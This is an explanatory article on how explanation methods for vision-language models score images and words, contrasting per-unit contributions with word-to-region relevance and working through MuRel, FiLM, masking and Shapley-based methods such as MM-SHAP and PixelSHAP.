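# Classifying explanation methods for vision-language models by what they measure

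## What can an explanation of a vision-language model measure?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images or video together with text and produces an answer, a text or a similarity score. People use such models to caption photographs, search video collections and ask questions about charts or X-rays. Each model is a neural network that computes with a very large set of learned numbers, and its output does not show which part of a picture it depends on. Explanation methods try to show this by scoring parts of the input. The scores do not all measure the same thing, and *A Survey on Interpretable Cross-modal Reasoning* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2023) sorts the methods that present their scores visually into two families by what they score.

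One picture is enough to tell the families of explanation methods apart. In *MUREL*, Cadene, Ben-younes and colleagues (2019) show their network, MuRel, a photograph of a woman with donuts and ask, "what is she eating?" The network answers "donut", and the explanation highlights two regions of the photograph, the woman's head and the donut.

An explanation can show how much each part of the photograph mattered for the answer. The result is a list of *contributions*, one for each part, giving how much that part adds to or takes from the output. An explanation can also show which word the model matched to which part, for instance whether "she" went with the head and "eating" with the donut. The result is then a table with a row for each word and a column for each part of the picture. Each number is a *cross-modal relevance*, a score for a pair made of some text and some piece of the image.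 (A modality is a type of input, such as text, images or sound.) The two regions in the donut example come from a list of contributions, so they aren't matched to individual words of the question.

The list and the table can disagree. Suppose a model strongly matches "she" to the head, but its answer stays "donut" when someone blurs the head. The head is highly relevant to one word but contributes almost nothing to the answer. Or suppose a bakery counter in the background raises the model's score for "donut". The counter contributes to the answer, although no word in the question refers to it. So a user who wants to know what an answer depends on can't find out from a picture of word-to-region matches.

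### What the models do

The model output that a contribution affects depends on the task. In visual question answering, the model receives an image and a question and produces an answer. Older systems pick the answer from a fixed set. MuRel computes a score for every possible answer and returns the one with the highest score. If that answer is "donut", the quantity to explain is the score for "donut", a single number.

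Retrieval means search across modalities. In image-text retrieval, the model ranks images by their similarity to a written query, or captions by their similarity to an image. Text-video retrieval does the same with clips, which the model handles as a series of still frames. The output is again one number per candidate, the similarity of the query and the clip, which an explanation has to account for.

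In captioning there may be no question at all. The model writes a description, one piece of text after another. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, an introductory book on these models, writes the probability of a text with pieces t₁ to tₙ, given the visual input v, as a product:

p(t₁, …, tₙ | v) = p(t₁ | v) × p(t₂ | t₁, v) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁, v)

Each factor is the probability of the next piece of text, given the picture and the text so far. A caption therefore has one output to explain for each piece, and the picture may matter a lot for one piece ("donut") and hardly at all for another ("a").

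A fourth task, grounding, is easily confused with explanation. The model receives a phrase such as "the small red cup on the left" and must choose the matching region from a set of candidates. Its output pairs words with part of an image, but that pairing is the model's answer, whether right or wrong, and we can still ask which parts of the image led to it.

### Where text and image meet

Most models in this literature use one of three designs, which differ in where the text and image interact. This difference affects what an explanation method can find inside the model.

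The simplest design uses separate encoders for images and text, each of which turns its input into a vector (a list of numbers). *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, a model with this design. Training pushes the vectors of matching images and captions together and those of mismatched pairs apart. CLIP compares an image vector v with a text vector t by computing their cosine similarity, v · t / (‖v‖ ‖t‖), which is high when the two vectors point the same way. To classify an image, a user writes the class names as short texts, and the model turns their similarities to the image into probabilities. CLIP compares text and image only through this final similarity, so it never compares the word "donut" with one corner of the photograph. An explanation method that gives word-to-region scores must therefore derive them some other way.

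Fusion models mix the two inputs earlier. ViLBERT and LXMERT, both from 2019, process text and images in separate streams of layers that exchange information through cross-attention, which lets the elements of one modality draw on those of the other. MuRel, an older type of fusion model, merges the question's vector with the vector of each image region. Many early fusion models took their image regions from an object detector, a separate network that draws boxes around objects.

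Generative models feed the image to a language model as if it were text. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced LLaVA, describes a simple version. A CLIP image encoder produces image features Z. A learned matrix W converts them into H = WZ, a sequence of vectors with the same number of dimensions as the language model's word vectors. These vectors are visual tokens (a token is one element of the sequence a language model processes, usually a word or part of a word). The language model then continues the sequence to write an answer. *Empirical Recipes for Efficient and Compact Vision-Language Models* (2026) says recent work has gradually converged on this arrangement.

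The Qwen team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that feeds in visual tokens at the start and also adds features from three levels of the image encoder to the first three layers of the language model. Image information thus enters at several points, and a method that examines only one of them will miss some of it. *Frontier Vision-Language Models* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey since updated to cover 2026, reports that the strongest recent model families train a single network on text, images and video from the start, and that the separate connecting component (W in LLaVA) shrinks, spreads out or disappears.

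### Units

Every explanation must first divide the input into *units*, the parts that receive scores. *MULTIVIZ* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) calls all such units "atoms". In text they are words, phrases or tokens, and in video they are usually frames. For images there are two main choices.

One choice is a grid. Many image encoders cut the picture into square patches, and older convolutional networks also end with a grid of vectors. Some models then combine neighboring cells into larger ones. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 64 × 64 = 4,096 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, then averages these down to 16 × 16 = 256 visual tokens. Each token that reaches the language model therefore represents a square 56 pixels wide. Qwen3-VL likewise compresses each block of 2 × 2 visual features into a single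 token. Scores for visual tokens cannot be finer than the tokens, even when they are displayed as a smooth picture.

The two families also scale differently. With 256 visual tokens and the four words of "what is she eating", a list of contributions for the image has 256 numbers, while a full table of cross-modal relevance has 4 × 256 = 1,024. That is too many to take in at once, so papers tend to show one row, the map for a chosen word.

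The other choice is to score objects or regions, often boxes from a detector. A box around a donut is easier to talk about than cell 143. But Xue and colleagues point out that the detector runs before the question is asked, so it may miss the object the question is about. They add that a box seldom follows an object's outline and may contain several objects. An object without a box gets no score, and readers of the explanation won't see that it is missing.

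Scores for both grid cells and boxes can also reflect information from elsewhere in the image, a problem that is worst for grids in modern encoders. Vo describes how, in a transformer, the type of network behind most current models, each patch's vector can take in information from every other patch. By the last layer, the vector at the donut's position carries information from all over the picture, so a high score there applies to that vector and only loosely to the 56 by 56 pixels beneath it. Methods that hide pixels in the original image avoid this problem.

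### Attention weights, masking, gradients and heatmaps

Scores come from a handful of basic operations, which later sections take up in detail.

An *attention weight* is the share that one element receives when a model forms a weighted average of several. If three regions have the vectors v₁, v₂ and v₃ and the weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the model passes on 0.7v₁ + 0.2v₂ + 0.1v₃. The weights are never negative and sum to one, so they can rank the regions but cannot show that a region counted against an answer. The model already computes them when it runs, so obtaining them takes little extra computation. They can provide explanations in both families. The result is a list if the question as a whole sets one weight per region, and a table if each word sets its own weights over the regions, as in cross-attention.

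*Masking* means hiding a unit, for example by blurring a region or replacing a word, and running the model again. If the probability of "donut" falls from 0.9 to 0.3 when someone blurs the donut, the region gets a score of 0.6. If the probability rises, the region was evidence against the answer. Masking needs no access to the inside of the model. This has become a practical advantage because, as *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) notes, many high-performing models offer only an interface for running them. Masking is slow, however, since each test takes another run.

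A *gradient* is the rate at which the output changes when the numbers representing a unit change very slightly. One backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all units, but this requires access to the network's internals. A gradient also describes the effect of a very small change, whereas masking removes the whole unit. When a model is already nearly certain of "donut", a small change to the donut region may barely affect the output even if removing the region would change the answer.

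This vocabulary is still in use. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) classifies the 11 existing methods it compares as attention-based, gradient-based, perturbation-based (masking and similar changes to the input) or prompting-based.

A *heatmap* is the usual way to show the result. It overlays the picture with colours, from cool for low scores to warm for high ones. The same red patch over the donut could stand for an attention weight, a drop in probability, a gradient, or the relevance of the single word "eating", and a reader cannot tell which from the colours alone.

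### The two families and their six subclasses

Xue and colleagues cover work published up to mid-2023. They divide explanations by form into five branches: visual, textual, graph, symbol and multimodal. For example, a sentence that justifies an answer is a textual explanation, and a small program that computes the answer step by step is a symbol explanation. Xue and colleagues place both families in the visual branch, calling them "single-modal contribution" and "cross-modal relevance", and divide each into three subclasses according to the units involved. Other reviews use different criteria. *Multimodal Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Rodis, Sardianos and colleagues, 2023) classifies explanations by the number of modalities, the processing stage and the type of method. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* starts with the type of model.

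| Family | Subclass | What receives a score | Methods in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-modal contribution | Visual object | Each object in the image or video | MuRel, VRANet, VizWiz-VQA |
| Single-modal contribution | Visual grid | Each grid cell of the image | FiLM, ZS-SBIR |
| Single-modal contribution | Region and word | Each image region and, separately, each word | InCrossMGs, UnICLAM, DIME, MultiViz |
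| Cross-modal relevance | Text and frame | Each pair of a text and a video frame | X-Pool, HBI |
| Cross-modal relevance | Phrase and object | Each pair of a phrase and an object | SHAN, IAIS, SLAN |
| Cross-modal relevance | Phrase and grid | Each pair of a phrase and a grid cell | t-RNetAttn, CRRN, MMT, DIME, MultiViz |

The table has 19 entries for 17 methods, because DIME and MultiViz produce both kinds of score and so appear in both families. Most of the other names belong to task-specific models that also produce something to visualise. MuRel, VRANet, FiLM and CRRN answer questions about images, and UnICLAM does so for medical scans. ZS-SBIR finds photographs that match a hand-drawn sketch. InCrossMGs detects irony in posts that combine a picture with text, X-Pool searches video, and MMT writes endings for illustrated stories. VizWiz-VQA refers to a 2022 paper by Chen, Anjum and Gurari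 on locating the visual evidence for answers to visually impaired people's questions. The survey lists that paper but does not discuss it alongside the others.

A "region and word" method scores each region and each word separately but doesn't score their combinations, so it doesn't belong with the pairs, despite its name. For the four-word question and 256 visual tokens of the earlier example, it gives 4 + 256 = 260 scores, compared with 4 × 256 = 1,024 for the pairs. A map that shows both "eating" and the donut in bright red is equally consistent with the model having connected them and with each having separately pushed it towards "donut".

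### What "single-modal" means

In most methods labeled "single-modal contribution", only the *unit* being scored belongs to one modality. The score depends on both the image and the question, although the label can suggest that it measures the image's contribution with the question removed.

MuRel combines each region's vector sᵢ with the question's vector q before it scores any region. This produces a new vector mᵢ = B(sᵢ, q), where B is a learned function that multiplies elements of one vector with elements of the other. All later steps, including the contribution map, use these mixed vectors, so the map depends on both the image and the question. If the question about the same photograph were "what colour is her hair?", the mixed vectors would be different, and the map could move from the donut to the hair.

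The text acts less directly in *FiLM* (Perez, Strub and colleagues, 2017), where a small network processes the question and produces two numbers, γ and β, for each feature map in the image network. A feature map is a grid that records how strongly some visual property is present at each location. The model replaces each feature map F with γF + β, which can amplify it, shrink it, reverse its sign or switch it off. The same γ and β apply at every location, so the question does not directly select a location. For example, the model might amplify the features for yellow and for rubber, which makes the response strongest where there are yellow rubber objects. Perez and colleagues visualise which locations supply the features behind the final answer, and find them near the objects that the question or the answer refers to. The survey correctly classifies this visualisation as a score for grid cells,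 but the map would be hard to interpret without knowing the question.

Even in CLIP, whose image encoder runs without any text, a patch's contribution depends on the caption. The image vector is the same for every caption, but its similarity to the caption vector varies, so a patch can increase the similarity with "a donut" and decrease the similarity with "an empty plate".

Let v be the image and q the text. A contribution has the form cᵢ(v, q), where i indexes the unit. A cross-modal relevance has the form rᵢⱼ(v, q), where i indexes the piece of text and j the piece of image. Both depend on the whole input, but they differ in the number of indices. A contribution in the strict sense would have the form cᵢ(v), without q. This is close to what *DIME* (Lyu, Liang and colleagues, 2022) calls a "unimodal contribution", which is information that the model gains from one modality without any interaction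 with the other.

### Explaining generated text

Most methods in the survey explain models with a compact output, such as one answer or one similarity. Today's generative models write sentences and often long chains of reasoning, so newer methods must handle longer outputs. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* names several, including TAM, which explains individual output tokens, and EAGLE, which searches step by step for the image regions that matter to a generated text. VTRACE, the method of *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), scores image and text tokens together and follows their influence through the intermediate reasoning. It also recalibrates the scores between the modalities, because joint scoring can rank image tokens too low compared with text. In the survey's terms, VTRACE computes region-and-word contributions, since it gives each input token its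 own score.

Explanations of generated text can differ in their target. In its reasoning test, the chest X-ray comparison explains the probability of the whole generated sequence, which gives one map for the entire text. A method that explains single tokens gives one map per token, so a caption of twelve tokens comes with twelve heatmaps. Placed side by side, these have the same shape as a table of cross-modal relevance, with text along one edge and image along the other, but their values mean something different. Each row holds the contributions to one token that the model wrote, while the phrase-and-object and phrase-and-grid subclasses of Xue and colleagues relate the image to phrases that the model received.

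## How is the contribution of objects, grid cells and words read from a model?

Some older networks pool the whole image into one vector just before they answer, in a way that shows which part of the image supplied each number. Counting how many numbers each part supplied gives a contribution map without extra runs or gradients. Cadene and colleagues built MuRel's map this way for objects, and Perez and colleagues had earlier made a closely related map for grid cells with FiLM. Today's generative models usually have no single pooled vector to count, because they pass a whole sequence of visual tokens to a language model. But the arithmetic of the two older maps is simple enough to check by hand, which makes it easy to see what a reader could wrongly conclude from them.

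### MuRel: counting channels

An object detector first proposes 36 regions of the photograph. Each region i has a box bᵢ and a vector vᵢ of 2,048 numbers that describes what is in the box. The 2,048 positions in the vector are called channels. A separate network turns the question into a vector q.

The regions then go through a module that updates their vectors. Write sᵢ for the current vector of region i, which starts out as vᵢ. The module fuses it with the question to get the mixed vector mᵢ = B(sᵢ, q), as the previous section described, and then compares every region with every other:

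rᵢⱼ = B(bᵢ, bⱼ) + B(mᵢ, mⱼ)

Each B has its own learned parameters. The first term concerns the positions of the two boxes, so it can learn relations such as "on top of", and the second concerns their content. For each region the module keeps the largest value in each channel over all partners, eᵢ = maxⱼ rᵢⱼ, and adds everything up:

new sᵢ = sᵢ + mᵢ + eᵢ

After this step, the vector for the woman's head can also contain information about the donut. The network whose maps Cadene and colleagues display runs the module three times with the same parameters.

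The network then applies max pooling, which keeps the largest value found in any region for each channel and discards the rest. This gives a vector s of 2,048 numbers, which the network combines with the question again to score every possible answer, ŷ = B(s, q). A region's contribution is the share of the 2,048 channels in which it had the largest value.

Here is the count for three objects and eight channels, with invented values:

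| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Channels won | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | **0.9** | 0.2 | **0.7** | 0.1 | 0.4 | **0.8** | 0.3 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.375 |
| Donut | 0.3 | **0.8** | 0.5 | **0.9** | **0.6** | 0.1 | **0.7** | 0.1 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Cup | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | **0.4** | 1 | 0.125 |
| Pooled vector s | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 8 | 1 |

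The donut gets the brightest box, the head a slightly dimmer one, and the cup nearly disappears.

Applying the same count after each pass through the module gives the map that would have resulted if the network had stopped there. In the published examples, regions drop out from one pass to the next. Cadene and colleagues also count channels to draw relations between regions. They find the region that eᵢ changed most, count how many channels of eᵢ each partner region supplied, and mark the partners with a share above 0.2. For a picture of someone playing a video game, with the answer "bowling", the marked relation links the hand holding the controller to the screen. Both ends of such a link are image regions, so this isn't cross-modal relevance in the survey's sense.

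The relations matter little to accuracy, although they are the most striking part of these figures. On VQA 2.0, a standard collection of questions about photographs, the network with repeated passes scored 64.72% without the pairwise comparison and 65.14% with it.

### FiLM: a similar map on a grid

Perez and colleagues tested FiLM on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple coloured shapes, with questions about each scene. The questions can be long ("How many green objects have the same size as the green metallic block?"), and each answer is one of 28 words. FiLM answered 97.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 92.6% for people.

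FiLM has no object detector. It turns a 224 × 224 pixel image into 128 feature maps, each a 14 × 14 grid of 196 cells, and each cell corresponds to a square 16 pixels wide. Four blocks of layers process these maps. Each block scales every map by γ and shifts it by β, and both values are computed from the question. The last part of the network produces 512 maps, keeps only the largest value from each, and passes these 512 numbers to a small classifier. Each number therefore comes from one cell. The figure shows how these cells are distributed over the image, much as MuRel's map does with 36 objects and 2,048 channels.

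The question affects the map because it changes which values are large. Over the validation questions, γ ranged from −15 to 19 with a sharp peak at zero, so the question switches many feature maps off or nearly off and amplifies a few. The pooling then tends to select places with the amplified features. When Perez and colleagues replaced γ with its average over the training set, so that it no longer varied with the question, accuracy fell by 65.4 percentage points. The same replacement for β lowered accuracy by only 1.0 point.

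For correctly answered questions, the highlighted locations sometimes lay on the one object the answer referred to and sometimes covered all the objects mentioned in the question, including some the answer didn't refer to. In the second case the final classifier still had to pick out the right object, and Perez and colleagues take this as evidence that the classifier does part of the reasoning. Their figure includes one wrong answer, where the highlighted locations matched the relevant objects less well.

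One example can't establish that bad maps go with bad answers, and another error in the same paper suggests that a map could look fine when the answer is wrong. In one scene, the network correctly counted one gray object and two cyan ones, then answered that there were as many gray things as cyan things. A map for that last question could highlight exactly the right three objects, because the mistake is in the comparison, which a map of locations doesn't show.

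Kuhnle, Xie and Copestake (2018), in *How clever is the FiLM model, and how clever can it be?*, trained FiLM to judge whether statements about simple scenes were true. It reached 100% accuracy on statements that something exists, such as "There is a red square". On relational statements, such as "A red cross is to the left of a yellow shape", it reached 50.6%, about the same as guessing, although training it first on easier spatial statements raised this to around 95%. These results give a broader reason for caution, because a network that finds both shapes but can't tell left from right could still produce a sensible map.

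### What the count leaves out

The step from "this region supplied many channels" to "the answer depended on this region" has a gap, because channels don't all matter equally to the answer. In MuRel the gap has a simple form. As the paper defines it, B multiplies elements of one vector with elements of the other and adds up the products with learned weights. Once the question is fixed, the score of an answer a is therefore a weighted sum of the pooled channels:

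ŷₐ = uₐ₁s₁ + uₐ₂s₂ + … + uₐₖsₖ

where k is the number of channels and the weights u depend on the question and the answer. Suppose that in the example above the weight for "donut" is 5 for channel 8 and 0.1 for the other seven. The cup's only channel then adds 5 × 0.4 = 2.0 to the score. The head's three channels add 0.24 and the donut's four add 0.30. The cup supplies 79% of the score for "donut", and its contribution on the map is 12.5%.

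A weight can also be negative, in which case winning the channel counts against the answer, but the map cannot show this. The map is also the same for every answer, because the count is finished before the network scores any of them. If "donut" narrowly beats "cake", both scores have the same map as their explanation.

MuRel's formula allows a better map. Summing uₐₖsₖ for each region over the channels where that region has the highest value would give a signed map for each answer, and the regions' values would add up exactly to the answer's score. A similar map for FiLM would be an approximation, because its classifier has a hidden layer and its channels therefore have no fixed weights.

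Even that map would leave out the second-highest value in each channel. In channel 7, the donut has a value of 0.7 and the cup 0.6. In channel 4, the donut has 0.9 and the cup 0.3. Removing the donut would barely change channel 7 but would lower channel 4 by two thirds, yet each channel adds the same 1/8 to the donut's contribution. Methods that hide a region and run the model again, which the next section covers, do measure this difference.

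A channel won by the head may not be about the head, because by the last pass each vector contains contributions from other regions. The count attributes all of these contributions to the box where they ended up.

A more serious problem is that the contributions always sum to one. The visualisations therefore don't show that the network relies on visual information to answer, although Cadene and colleagues write that they do. A model can learn that questions about the colour of bananas usually have the answer "yellow", and give that answer for a picture of a green banana. Even if the question alone settled the answer, the pooled vector would still come entirely from image regions, and the banana's region might well supply most of the channels.

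MuRel's results give reason to take this possibility seriously. VQA-CP v2 rearranges the data in VQA 2.0 so that the common answers to each type of question differ between training and testing. MuRel's accuracy was 39.54% on VQA-CP v2, compared with 65.14% on VQA 2.0. On the yes/no questions in VQA-CP v2 it was 42.85%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. MuRel did beat an attention-based network of the same size, which scored 38.04% overall, but it evidently relied a good deal on which answers were common in training.

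### Do the maps match human intuition?

Cadene and colleagues also say that their maps "match human intuition", and give examples. This is a claim about plausibility, which is how well a map agrees with what a person would expect to see highlighted. Plausibility differs from faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what the model used. In the banana case, the map would be plausible but unfaithful.

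Measuring plausibility requires image regions marked by people. *Grounding Answers for Visual Questions Asked by Visually Impaired People* (Chen, Anjum and Gurari, 2022) provides 9,998 of them, for photographs taken by blind people and the questions they asked about their surroundings. Crowdworkers saw the image, question and answer, and outlined the visual evidence. The survey's table lists this dataset as VizWiz-VQA. It contains human judgments, not model scores, so the other methods in its row can be evaluated against it.

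Chen and colleagues compared leading models with these outlines and found that the models often failed to identify the correct evidence, especially when it was a small part of the image or when the question required reading text. Some of these models may still have answered correctly, and the comparison is most informative in those cases.

The marked regions are an imperfect yardstick. They tend to lie near the middle of the picture, so a map that always highlights the centre would overlap many of them. On a scale from 0 to 1, their centres average 0.48 horizontally and 0.51 vertically, with standard deviations of about 0.15. Chen and colleagues also kept only questions whose answer belongs to a single region, which leaves out cases where the evidence is spread over separate places. For questions about a property such as the colour of a shirt, they told the crowdworkers to outline everything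 that would lead to the answer. If a model used only one sleeve to identify the colour, even a perfectly faithful map would get a poor overlap score.

### Objects compared with grid cells

Maps of objects are easier to read than maps of grid cells. With only 36 boxes, MuRel can also compare all 36 × 36 = 1,296 pairs. The same comparison on FiLM's grid would involve 196 × 196 = 38,416 pairs. FiLM's convolutions instead combine each cell with its immediate neighbours, block by block.

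A drawback of this method is that it depends on the detector. A missed object leaves a gap in the map and can also inflate the contributions of other objects. In the example, deleting the donut's row gives all four of its channels to the cup. The cup's contribution rises from 0.125 to 0.625, and it becomes the brightest object in the picture, although nothing about the cup has changed. Duplicate boxes have the opposite effect, because two boxes around the same donut would divide its channels between them, and each would look less important than the donut is.

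A grid covers the whole image, so no region is left out, but its cells don't correspond to objects. If a donut covers a dozen cells, its contribution is split among them, and a fair comparison with the head requires adding up the cells of each. Xue and colleagues argue that grids neglect the global characteristics of an object. Small or partly hidden objects are also difficult, since a 16-pixel cell can contain pieces of several things. Many of FiLM's errors on CLEVR involved partly hidden objects, and Perez and colleagues suggest that a finer grid would help.

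The evidence on this last point is mixed. Kuhnle and colleagues also found that overlap between objects could severely impair FiLM's training. On statements about numbers of objects, it reached 99.6% when no objects overlapped and 55.2% when they could overlap by up to a quarter of their area. But they suspect the cause was colour, since a shape in front of another appears against an unusual background instead of the normal black. If so, a finer grid would not fix the problem.

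A cell's score can also reflect other parts of the image, as the previous section explained. In one experiment with FiLM, Perez and colleagues removed every operation in the later layers that could carry information from one cell to another, along with the extra inputs that gave each cell's position. The network still answered 95.3% of the questions correctly, including many about spatial relations. The features of each cell, which came from a pretrained image network, must already have contained information about the cell's surroundings.

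### Attention weights and learned masks

The other systems in this part of the survey display different quantities, even though the pictures look alike. VRANet, like MuRel, uses detected objects. Xue and colleagues describe its display as showing each object's attention weight as a number printed on the object. That weight applies to a whole vector, whereas in MuRel some channels can come from one object and the rest from another.

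InCrossMGs, the irony detector, also displays attention. It builds graphs whose nodes are pieces of the text and the image, and its visualizations show how the model attends to places where the two don't fit together. The follow-up, *Multi-Modal Sarcasm Detection via Cross-Modal Graph Convolutional Network* by Liang, Lou and colleagues, starts from detected objects and uses short descriptions of them to link them to the text. Researchers disagree about whether attention weights are good evidence of what a model used, and a later section covers that dispute.

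*Zero-Shot Everything Sketch-Based Image Retrieval, and in Explainable Style* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023) matches hand-drawn sketches to photographs. Both inputs are pictures, so the method fits only partly in a survey of vision and language. It divides each picture into 196 visual tokens and adds an extra token that gathers information about the whole picture. It uses the extra token's attention to each visual token as that token's contribution score and displays the scores as a heatmap.

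The model can also use the score to discard tokens, keeping only those with the highest attention at three points in the network. Lin and colleagues measured the effect on Sketchy, a standard set of sketches and photographs. With a keep rate of 0.7, retrieval quality (mean average precision, where 1 is perfect) fell only from 0.698 to 0.671, while the time per comparison fell by more than half. With a keep rate of 0.5, retrieval quality fell to 0.596. So the patches with the lowest scores were mostly dispensable, which is more than MuRel's or FiLM's figures establish. A comparison with randomly discarded patches is needed to tell how much of this is due to the scores, since sketches are largely blank paper and photographs contain plenty of background.

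The same model also produces a table of similarities between sketch patches and photo patches. Lin and colleagues find the most influential pair by removing one pair at a time and measuring how far the matching score falls. For a drawing of a deer, the largest drop, about 17%, came from removing a pair at the antlers.

*UnICLAM* (Zhan, Peng and colleagues, 2022), a system for answering questions about medical scans, is the hardest to fit under the heading of contribution. It trains two kinds of network against each other. Masking networks cover parts of a scan or a text so that the encoders represent the covered version as differently as possible from the original, while the encoders learn to represent the two versions alike. The explanation displays the resulting masks, four for the image and two for the question, each in its own colour. The colours distinguish the masks and do not form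 a scale from low to high.

In an example about the location of the aortic arch, the masks highlight the words "where" and "aortic arch" in the question and outline the arch and the lungs on the X-ray. Zhan and colleagues find these masks more precise than heatmaps made with Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, and faster to produce, at 0.02 seconds per image compared with 0.08. On a set of radiology questions, training with the learned masks gave 73.2% correct answers, compared with 71.4% for training with random masks.

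UnICLAM's image masks come from a network that receives only the image, so a question about the heart and a question about the lungs would get the same masks for the same X-ray. After training, UnICLAM answers questions from the complete scan and the complete question, without the masks. The masks can show which structures the masking network learned to separate, which a doctor may find helpful, but they don't show how the model reached its answer.

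## How is contribution measured by removing regions or words?

Masking directly tests what the model would answer if the donut weren't there, by hiding the donut and running the model again. A count of channels can't show this. It is difficult to choose what should replace a hidden region or word, and how to divide the input into these units.

Hiding one unit at a time also gives misleading scores when several units carry the same information. Suppose a photograph shows two donuts, and the model gives "donut" a probability of 0.9 as long as at least one is visible. Hiding either donut alone doesn't change the probability, so each gets a score of zero, even though hiding both lowers the probability to 0.1.

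### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution in 1953 for a different problem, how to divide a reward fairly among players who earned it together. Here the players are the units and the reward is the model's output. Start with every unit hidden, reveal them one by one in some order, and note how much the output changes when unit j appears. The Shapley value of j is the average of this change over all possible orders:

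φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ val(S ∪ {j}) − val(S) ]

n is the number of units, and S is a set of units already visible when j appears. The sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain j, including the empty set. val(S) is the model's output when only the units in S are visible, so the second bracket is the change in output when j is added to S. The first bracket is the fraction of the n! orders in which exactly the units in S come before j, since there are |S|! ways to arrange the units before j and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after it.

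With two donuts there are two orders. The left donut raises the probability by 0.8 if it appears first and by nothing if it appears second, so its value is the average, 0.4. The right donut also gets 0.4. The two values add up to 0.8, the difference in probability between the complete picture and the fully hidden one. Shapley values always add up to this difference. Units with the same effects get the same value, a unit that never changes the output gets zero, and values for several outputs can be added or averaged.

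The formula requires the model's output for every possible set of visible units. Each unit is either visible or hidden, so n units give 2ⁿ sets, which means 65,536 model runs for 16 units and about 1.1 trillion for 40. In practice, researchers run the model on a sample of the sets and estimate the average from those.

The accuracy of a sampled Shapley estimate depends on which sets of units are chosen. Kernel SHAP, a common estimation method, fits a linear model to the sampled outputs and gives most weight to sets that are nearly empty or nearly complete. With 12 units, a set with one visible unit has about 250 times the weight of a set with six. *Interpreting Vision and Language Generative Models with Semantic Visual Priors* (Cafagna, Rojas-Barahona and colleagues, 2023) therefore runs the model on sets in order of weight, starting with the highest, instead of drawing them at random. This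 gave errors orders of magnitude smaller than random sampling did, but the paper tested only large samples of between an eighth and a half of all sets.

### MM-SHAP: a share for each modality

*MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) uses Shapley values to measure how much a model relies on the text and how much on the image. Earlier studies removed one modality and measured how much accuracy fell. This measure is of little use when the model was already wrong, since the model may have used the image but misread it. It also fails when the task is to judge whether a caption fits a picture. A model that correctly rejects a caption about a cat for a photograph of a dog will also reject it when the photograph is missing, so accuracy doesn't fall and the image appears not to matter.

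MM-SHAP divides the picture into patches, usually 16, and uses more patches for longer texts so that the two modalities have similar numbers of units. It hides a word by replacing it with a mask token and a patch by setting its pixels to zero. For p units, it runs the model on 2p + 1 random sets of units, which is about 81 runs for a typical caption. It then adds up the absolute Shapley values separately for text tokens (Φ_T) and patches (Φ_I). The text share is Φ_T / (Φ_T + Φ_I), and the image share is the rest.

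For photographs with their correct captions, the text share was 50.3% in CLIP and 35.5% in LXMERT. In four versions of ALBEF, a fusion model that also aligns separate image and text encoders, it ranged from 56.6% to 64.1%. Accuracy-based studies had disagreed about whether such models rely more on text or on images, and these results suggest that the balance varies by model. It also varies by input, as LXMERT's text share rose to 62.8% when the captions were mismatched.

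The shares barely correlated with accuracy (about 0.02 in most tests). One version of ALBEF gave the same answer for every pair in a benchmark of subtly altered captions, but its text share was still 62.4%. So a share of around 50% doesn't mean that a model combines text and image well, or even that it can do the task.

The shares also depend on how finely each modality is divided. Suppose a patch has a Shapley value of 0.1 because one half of it adds 0.3 and the other half takes away 0.2. MM-SHAP ignores the signs, so the patch adds 0.1 to the image's total if it is left whole and 0.5 if it is split in two. Matching the number of patches to the number of tokens is a reasonable convention, but another convention could give different shares.

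VTRACE, the method in *Tracing the Evidence*, avoids this by treating the whole image as one unit and the whole text as the other. Two units form only four sets, so the calculation is exact. D_I is the fall in the output's log-probability when padding tokens replace the image, D_T is the fall when they replace the text, and D_IT is the fall when they replace both. The image's Shapley value is ½[D_I + (D_IT − D_T)]. If D_I, D_T and D_IT are 3, 5 and 6, the image's value is 2 and the text's is 4. VTRACE would then scale its scores for single tokens so that the image tokens' scores add up to a third of the total.

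Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, later studied models that generate text. Text contributed more than images in every model and task they examined. Images contributed more when the models wrote explanations than when they gave answers, and the difference was larger for reasoning written before the answer than for explanations written after it.

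Scoring every token in a current model takes much more computation, since one image can contain more than a thousand tokens. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) introduces Seq2SHAP, which trains a small network to predict the Shapley values. Predicting them takes two runs of the model and one pass through the small network, instead of thousands of runs of the model. The paper uses the values to measure how much an answer relies on language patterns learned in training. The values' accuracy depends on the small network, which may make errors on unfamiliar pictures.

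### PixelSHAP: removing whole objects

Square patches rarely match objects. *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (Goldshmidt, 2025) uses a detector to find the objects in a picture and a segmentation model to trace their outlines. PixelSHAP then hides different combinations of objects and runs the model on the same question each time. The value val(S) is the cosine similarity between the original answer and the new one, after a separate text-embedding model has turned both into vectors. Cafagna and colleagues had already scored whole captions in much the same way.

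This approach needs only the written answers, so it works with closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. But it measures the change in the answer's overall meaning, not the change in the original answer's probability. "There is a dog" and "there is no dog" may have similar vectors because both are about a dog.

To save runs, PixelSHAP first hides each object on its own, then hides random combinations. Goldshmidt cites earlier work on text prompts that found a 92% correlation between single removals and exact Shapley values. Single removals fail for the two donuts, so the combinations matter most in pictures with several similar objects.

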